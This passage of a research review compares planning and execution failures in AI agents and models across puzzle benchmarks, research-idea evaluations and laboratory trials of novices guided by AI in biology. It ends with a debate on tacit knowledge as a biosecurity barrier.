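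Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something like it occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household chores), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (general research questions). They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it can't find a better approach.

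### How many steps models can take at once

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single reply, looking up each word's number and adding it to a total, while still getting the right total at least 80% of the time. None of the models they tested without written reasoning managed more than six words, but the leading models of 2025 did far better when they could reason in writing first.

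| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These models are now several generations old. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can carry out many steps in sequence, since it could in principle add the numbers in parallel. So the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Thinking helped greatly on this test too.

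More recent work uses different tasks, so its step counts can't be added to this table. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, an algorithm for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. One wrong digit would have made the final answer wrong. The system made the arithmetic reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the answers, which in effect raises r in the recovery formula.

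### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave thinking models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily larger. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for much more. Many readers took the paper as proof that AI models cannot really reason.

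The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 8 discs need 255. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 discs.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the experiment's design. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the full solution for more than 12 or 13 discs. A corrected version concedes that most models failed before 9 discs, well short of that limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short rather than running out of tokens.

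Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs, but pointed out that with 8 discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the model could run out of space. This is good evidence against the explanation based on length limits. They also switched off the randomness with which DeepSeek-R1 chooses its words, and it still failed. That does not rule out execution errors, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

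Sinha and colleagues argue that execution errors explain the failures. The models evidently knew how to solve the puzzle, they say, because they followed the solution correctly for many moves before making a mistake. An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues supports this, because models given the solution algorithm in the prompt failed at about the same point as before. If the models' problem had been finding the plan, giving them the plan should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues instead regard the result as a further sign of weak reasoning, since following an algorithm should be easier than devising one.

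A constant error rate explains only part of the pattern. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, the horizon formula would predict success on 1% of 8-disc puzzles, close to the actual result, but on only 58% of 5-disc puzzles, nearly all of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved. The model also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12. Its error rate per move must have depended on puzzle size, much as the error rate did in Zhao's arithmetic chains.

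Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they almost always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. Here the model supplies the plan and a computer carries it out, so the result suggests that the models had a sound plan for puzzles they could not complete step by step. Shojaee and colleagues object that the models have probably seen such programs in their training data, and that using one does not test whether a model can follow the steps itself.

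In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around 8 discs, so answer length was not the whole problem. But each request started partway through the puzzle, so the model had to work out again what to do next, and the test can't separate planning errors from execution errors. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as 4 discs and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

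River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, provides quite different evidence. Several pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed these cases from the revised version and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

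Compounding errors are a poor explanation for failure on such a short puzzle. A model with 98% step accuracy would complete 11 moves 80% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about 4. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed, so the difficulty seems to be in finding a plan.

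The models seem to fail on the Tower of Hanoi mainly in execution and on River Crossing mainly in planning. The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include following a procedure exactly, while Sinha and colleagues treat it as a separate skill. Developers can often work around weak execution by having the model write a program or, as *LEAD* (2026) recommends for long puzzles, by dividing the task into smaller pieces. Neither method helps much if the model cannot find a sound plan.

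## Research ideas judged before and after being carried out

A research proposal is a plan that experts often have to judge before anyone has carried it out, for instance when they award grants. Unlike the agents in the previous section, researchers are usually good at following a plan. So if a skilled researcher spends weeks implementing an idea faithfully and it still doesn't work, the most likely reason is that the idea was plausible but not sound.

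### The ideation-execution study

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares expert opinions of research ideas with what happened when people carried them out. The ideas came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). They all proposed new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics that included reducing bias and improving factual accuracy.

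In the earlier experiment, 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) each wrote one idea. For each topic, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by comparing them in pairs. The study used the agent's top-ranked ideas as one set, and its first author chose the best AI ideas by hand for a second set. A language model then rewrote all the ideas, human and AI, in the same style. Expert reviewers, who didn't know where each idea came from, rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

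For the execution study, 43 researchers chose their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of them an idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or the agent had proposed the idea.

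| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | How much further AI ideas fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas. The typical AI idea ended up between a 3 and a 5 on the second group's scale, where a 3 meant that the method was mostly on par with existing ones and a 5 meant mixed results with small gains.

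The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished behind on every measure, but this final ranking is less certain because none of the differences is significant when each idea counts once. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes most of the differences significant, but reviews of the same project are not independent, so counting by idea is the better test.

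The AI ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on effectiveness before being carried out and 0.66 points lower afterwards. Their score therefore fell by 1.83 points more, as the table shows, and nearly two thirds of that difference comes from the loss of their initial lead. This is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

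The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that the value of an AI idea called "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After execution, almost all of them considered the results. A reviewer of "Empathetic Cascading Networks" saw no marked improvement over a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also complained about high computing costs and missing comparisons with other methods, although the missing comparisons may reflect the executor's choices as well as the idea.

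Scores before execution were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. The strongest of the eight correlations was −0.32, for the excitement of AI ideas, which would mean that ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. But with 24 ideas, a correlation has to be above about 0.40 or below about −0.40 to be significant, so that result could easily be due to chance.

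Noisy scores also weaken correlations, as with the ALFWorld plans earlier, and the first set of scores was very noisy. The 2024 study split its reviewers into two halves and compared which ideas each half placed near the top or bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers of full conference papers reached 66–72% on the same measure. These scores could therefore hide a modest relationship between an idea's appeal and its results.

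### Other explanations for the fall

High scores tend to fall on a second measurement, because luck usually contributed to the first. Researchers were assigned ideas at random, so nobody picked the AI ideas for their high review scores, but the ones they carried out happened to have scored unusually well. Those ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of AI ideas averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The human ideas they carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49.

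If these differences were pure luck, the AI ideas should fall by about 0.48 points and the human ideas should rise by 0.27. That would explain 0.75 of the 1.83 points and leave about 1.1 unexplained. On novelty, the same calculation explains only 0.03 of 1.04 points. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains part of the result on effectiveness, but not all of it.

Selection before the reviews could also have favoured the AI ideas. The agent submitted only its top-ranked ideas from about 200 on each topic, whereas each person submitted one idea, which they placed on average around the top 43% of their past ideas. Picking the most appealing of many ideas will raise their appeal more than their soundness. However, the agent's rankings agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, so this effect was probably stronger for the AI ideas that the first author chose by hand.

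If the second group of reviewers had only been stricter, scores would have fallen for both kinds of idea, but the human ideas' scores barely changed on three of the four measures. The second group also did not use a narrower range of scores, which would have lowered the higher-scoring ideas more. Its effectiveness scores were more spread out than the first group's.

Changes during execution explain little of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, mostly to datasets, models and prompts. The most damaging change was to replace human assessment of the results with automatic assessment in six AI ideas, to save time and money. At least one reviewer later criticized this as a weakness. Without those six ideas, the fall in effectiveness was slightly larger, at 1.92 points. Researchers spent less time on AI ideas than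 on human ones (94 hours compared with 113), but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

The study therefore provides solid evidence that this agent's ideas looked better than they were. The agent used a model from June 2024, now many generations old, and its ideas were all about prompting, so the size of the fall is not a good estimate for current models or other kinds of research.

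### Predicting which ideas will work

Experts also struggle to predict which of two methods will perform better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 NLP researchers to do this for 45 difficult pairs of methods from published papers. Five researchers voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

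Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4%). They also tested it on 33 unpublished results from ideas that researchers had carried out for Si's project. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of these cases, too few to rule out luck.

Newer models can make useful predictions about more specific changes. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a system, such as a small language model and how it is trained, and asked how much various changes would improve the system. Across five such systems, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.51. It rose to 0.77 when Opus 5 could also read records of earlier experiments on the same system.

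These correlations are far higher than those in the ideation-execution study, partly because the task is easier to define. Opus 5 had to predict a measured gain from a specific change to a known system, while Si's reviewers had to imagine a whole project, which other reviewers then judged. The records helped more than extra reasoning did. In one of the five systems, increasing reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

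### Learning from results

When experiments require few enough resources, an AI system can try its ideas and use the results to propose better ones. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes ideas in ordinary English, a model turns each one into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of computers runs the programs and returns their scores.

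The experiments covered two tasks. One was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the other was to train a small language model to a set standard in less time. On the mathematics task, the average idea lowered accuracy. The original method reached 48.0%, while ideas that went beyond adjusting existing settings averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on which model proposed them.

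The system then searched for better ideas over ten rounds. Each round after the first combined variations on ideas that had beaten the original method with entirely new ideas. The best result on the mathematics problem was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford course achieved. On the other problem, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still far from the human record of 2.1 minutes.

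With GPT-5, the search did better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback and keeping the best, so the earlier results helped. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped finding improvements, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept benefiting from more rounds. The 69.4% is also somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of hundreds of scores on the same set of problems. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on other data or at a larger scale.

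Using the results to train the model that proposes the ideas was less successful. After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problem, the average score of the model's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the training-time problem, the model converged on two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

This probably happened because an idea scored zero if its code failed to run, which made simple ideas safer than ambitious ones. The score also couldn't show whether an idea was unsound or the coding model had failed to implement it. The choice of coding model made a large difference. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a result when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote it.

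### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a person or model chooses experiments by keeping the coding model fixed. The researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

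The main score compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt for each as the standard.

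Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempt. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring the experts on only the other seven barely changed the result.

Both the experts and the models succeeded without inventing much. Most of the experts' final submissions, and most of the 540 submissions from 18 models, combined known techniques, and none contained an entirely new component. The experts were better than the models at judging whether a small improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement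 was real.

Claude Opus 5.0 also did worse without a clear score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the intermediate scores, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the scores while they worked.

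TasteVal does not contradict the ideation-execution study, because it gives the model feedback. A model that starts with a bad idea loses a few hours of computing time and can try something else, whereas the researchers in Si's study had to spend about 100 hours on whatever idea they received. Opus 5.5 could do very well on TasteVal even if many of its first ideas were bad.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can pick their best experiments in advance. Six models read seven NLP papers, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. A separate program then attempted them all, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random choices would, but not clearly more often than the first experiment each model had written down.

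### LabBench

In biology, an experiment can take weeks, so a poor choice wastes more time. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests such choices with 20 tasks based on real records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, but not the decision itself, and has to say what should happen next. Its score depends on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

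GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying what something is, such as what a measurement represents, but 21% for criteria about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activates the NF-κB signalling pathway, but nobody has tested whether this activation causes the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to give the top rank to the experiment that could distinguish causation from correlation, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

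One-sentence hints also corrected the main decision in four other tasks. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. That is plausible, but people who knew the answers wrote the hints. The hints told the model what to look for, which is a large part of choosing an experiment. GPT-6 Astra also tried each task only once with its hint.

The low scores also call for some caution. Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, uses the results to advertise that it can produce more tasks of this kind, so it benefits if current models appear to need them. It also made tasks harder when a test agent solved them too easily, which lowers scores by design. It reports no scores for human biologists, so readers can't tell whether 21% is unusually low.

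### Results and agreement measure different things

TasteVal scores what a choice leads to, while LabBench mainly scores whether an agent agrees with a laboratory. Even an agent with perfect judgement can disagree with the laboratory. Suppose three experiments would be equally informative, and the laboratory picks one because it already has the materials. An agent that doesn't know this would match the laboratory's choice only a third of the time, even though its choices would be just as informative.

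Measuring agreement also can't show that an agent is better than the people it is compared with. If the laboratory made a mistake, an agent would score higher by copying it than by avoiding it. A multiplier above 1 on TasteVal, by contrast, means the model outperformed the experts.

A judge's disagreement with researchers about which idea is better is informative only if someone has tried the alternative. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of research ideas, each containing an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. It may have been misled by ideas that only sounded better, but some of the rewrites might actually have been better. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, therefore report how often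 models agree with authors about what to study next, without treating the authors' choices as correct.

Scoring by results works best when experiments are quick and success is easy to measure, which may be why TasteVal's tasks have those features. A model could do well on them and still be poor at choosing a month-long experiment meant mainly to rule out an explanation. Luck also affects results, so a good choice can turn out badly in any single run.

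The ideal test would be to carry out both the laboratory's choice and the agent's. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) comes close to this for AI agents on long tasks. It takes several attempts that are equivalent up to some decision, follows each to the end, and labels the choice that led to the better outcome as correct. In a biology laboratory, the same test would require weeks of extra work at every decision.

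## Laboratory trials of novices guided by AI

A beginner who follows an AI model's advice in a biology laboratory may fail because the advice is wrong or because their technique is poor. Several recent trials have measured uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether AI enables untrained people to do dangerous biology, but their results also help to distinguish unsound plans from poor execution.

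### Written tests

The simplest trials test only the written plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had non-experts write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology experiment. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used AI as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

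Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean the AI group was almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol. The difference depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had written a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be 34%. If 50% had, the AI group's rate would be 82%, which is less than twice as high.

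AISI grades protocols written by AI models alone on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. It has tested some of these protocols in a laboratory to check the grades. If AISI held the novices to a similar standard, "feasible" is closer to sound than to merely plausible. However, the novices in this test did not have to carry out what they wrote.

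In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also found large gains on biology tasks that require only a computer. They gave novices eight sets of these tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models from mid-2025 raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is again an odds ratio. On questions about virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

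Only ten people answered the shorter questions, using AI on some tasks and the internet alone on others, so much of this result depends on a few individuals. The gain disappeared on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Both groups had received the main research paper they needed, which probably removed much of AI's advantage. The participants' instructions were also missing a section by mistake, and some models refused to answer.

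The novices often did worse than the AI models they were consulting. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, but novices with AI scored only 25%, below the experts' 33%. The novices failed to use some of the information the models could provide, even though the test required no practical skill. They also had trouble judging whether they were right. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without it.

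### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest test of whether such gains carry over to a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

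The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The models ran without the safety filters that companies usually add to block dangerous questions.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

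| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of all three core tasks (the last row) as their main measure. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result surprised many experts, whose forecasts had been much higher.

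The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% versus 63%). That significant result is weak evidence because the researchers tested several tasks in more than one way.

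The success rate for the whole workflow is low partly because a person had to succeed at every core task. If success on each task were independent of the others, multiplying the three rates would give 2% for the AI group and just over 1% for the internet group. The actual rates were higher because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly, and because nobody could start virus production until they had successfully grown cells.

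### Partial progress and low statistical power

That table counts a person who completes nine tenths of a task as a failure, the same as one who never starts it. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA.

The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Within each task, people who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. An analysis that measured how far people got through each task's sequence of steps put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

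The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a drop of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they realised how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

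Low success rates also weakened the main comparison. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. With that baseline, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

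The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 AI on novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Its tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to join the separate tasks into one continuous process.

### How the participants used AI

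The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. But over the eight weeks they came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video shows what a technique looks like, which may help a beginner more than a written description.

The models' usefulness depended on the task. Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, which the models often got wrong. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

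Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an article for METR (2026) that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do, because they measure the model and the user's skill with it together. He notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

Within the trial, however, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. These comparisons are observational, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, but the results give little support to the idea that more prompting would have been enough.

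### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Hong and colleagues' results for assembling DNA originally seemed to show that nearly everyone who requested materials had a good plan, but that most lacked the practical skill to carry it out. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task.

A later analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND considerably changes the interpretation of those results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Many participants whose requests had counted as correct had asked for several items, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that they often went on to use the wrong ones.

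The researchers therefore recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt.

| AI group, assembling DNA | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those counted as choosing correctly | 21% | 41% |

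The success formula from the start of the report shows what has changed. A wrong choice of materials or method could not produce the right result here, so the term for unsound plans drops out:

P(success) = P(sound) × P(success | sound)

Original count: 0.93 × 0.21 = 0.20

Recount: 0.48 × 0.41 = 0.20

The overall success rate is the same in both counts, but the recount classifies many more of the failures as wrong choices. In the original count, 4 of the 48 people who started and failed had made a wrong choice, and the other 44 had failed despite choosing correctly. In the recount, those numbers were 31 and 17.

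The two counts also imply very different benefits from better advice. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who actually chose correctly, successes would rise from 12 to 13 on the original count, but to about 25 on the recount, a third of the whole AI group.

That second figure is probably optimistic, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory, in which case the others would have failed more often even with perfect advice. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

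Counting only the last attempt can also make an execution failure look like a planning failure. A participant might choose correctly at first, fail because of poor technique, conclude that the plan was wrong and switch to a worse one. The recount would then record a wrong choice. Agents on websites can likewise abandon a sound plan because one click failed.

Novices also contributed to some of the wrong choices. The older models handled low-quality prompts poorly, so a novice who left out important information was more likely to get bad advice. An expert might have asked a better question or noticed that the answer made no sense. These failures are better described as failures in choosing what to do, which the novice and the model did together.

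The recount covers one task and one group, so it can't show whether people with only the internet chose wrongly more or less often. They completed the task at about the same rate as the AI group. The recount also doesn't explain the results on the other tasks. Even if better advice had doubled success at assembling DNA, that wouldn't explain why only 18% of the AI group produced the virus.

### What newer models might change

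Rodriguez and colleagues also tested 2026 models and report that these no longer make several of the consequential mistakes of the mid-2025 models. The newer models recommended the right materials and method for assembling the DNA, and poor prompts affected them less. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

That is a reasonable expectation for this task, because the recount leaves much room for better choices. But even when a model's answer is correct, a person still has to act on it. Zhang and colleagues' participants often did worse than the models they were using, and Hong and colleagues' participants had to turn the advice into physical work over many days. The gain from a newer model could therefore be much smaller than the improvement in its answers.

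Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Righetti writes that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check whether cheaper written tests are still reliable. Active Site says it plans to repeat the work as models change.

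### Smaller laboratory studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common three-day procedure. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

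| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group was ahead in every row, but by no more than two people. If AI made no difference and four of the ten participants would have succeeded on their first try anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably hid some failures and may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

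The study is more useful for its observations. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, much as web agents sometimes try to click on things that aren't on the page. Switching to o1 with its research mode seemed to solve this, but some participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how AI changes people's behaviour rather than on whether a difference is statistically significant. Detailed observation helps to explain failures, as the notebooks did in the Active Site trial. But it can't replace comparing success rates, because a participant may seem to be getting useful help and still do no better than someone with a search engine.

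AISI has reported more encouraging results from its own laboratory studies. It says novices with access to a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no numbers for either finding, so readers can't tell how many people succeeded or how they compared with people without AI. The link between heavier use and success could arise because motivated people both ask more questions and work harder at the bench.

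AISI's other tests show that the advice could be uneven. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments, yet models still struggled to design complete DNA constructs, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order. The troubleshooting scores would suggest a large uplift in the Active Site trial. The design errors are similar to the problem that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

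### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as recognizing unhealthy cells by sight. Many biosecurity researchers regard it as an important barrier to misuse. If they are right, better plans will not help a novice much, because the skill the novice lacks was never written down.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that the barrier is strong because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and trained senses, which people acquire by working beside someone experienced. In Olvera's view, an AI model could read everything ever published and still lack this knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) similarly emphasises practical skill at the bench, including the many small decisions that researchers leave out of their published methods.

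*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a reply on behalf of SecureBio, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty, and gives rough estimates of how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
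| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers to novices, but argue that basic work doesn't always need them and that critics exaggerate the difficulty of the skills at the top. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology.

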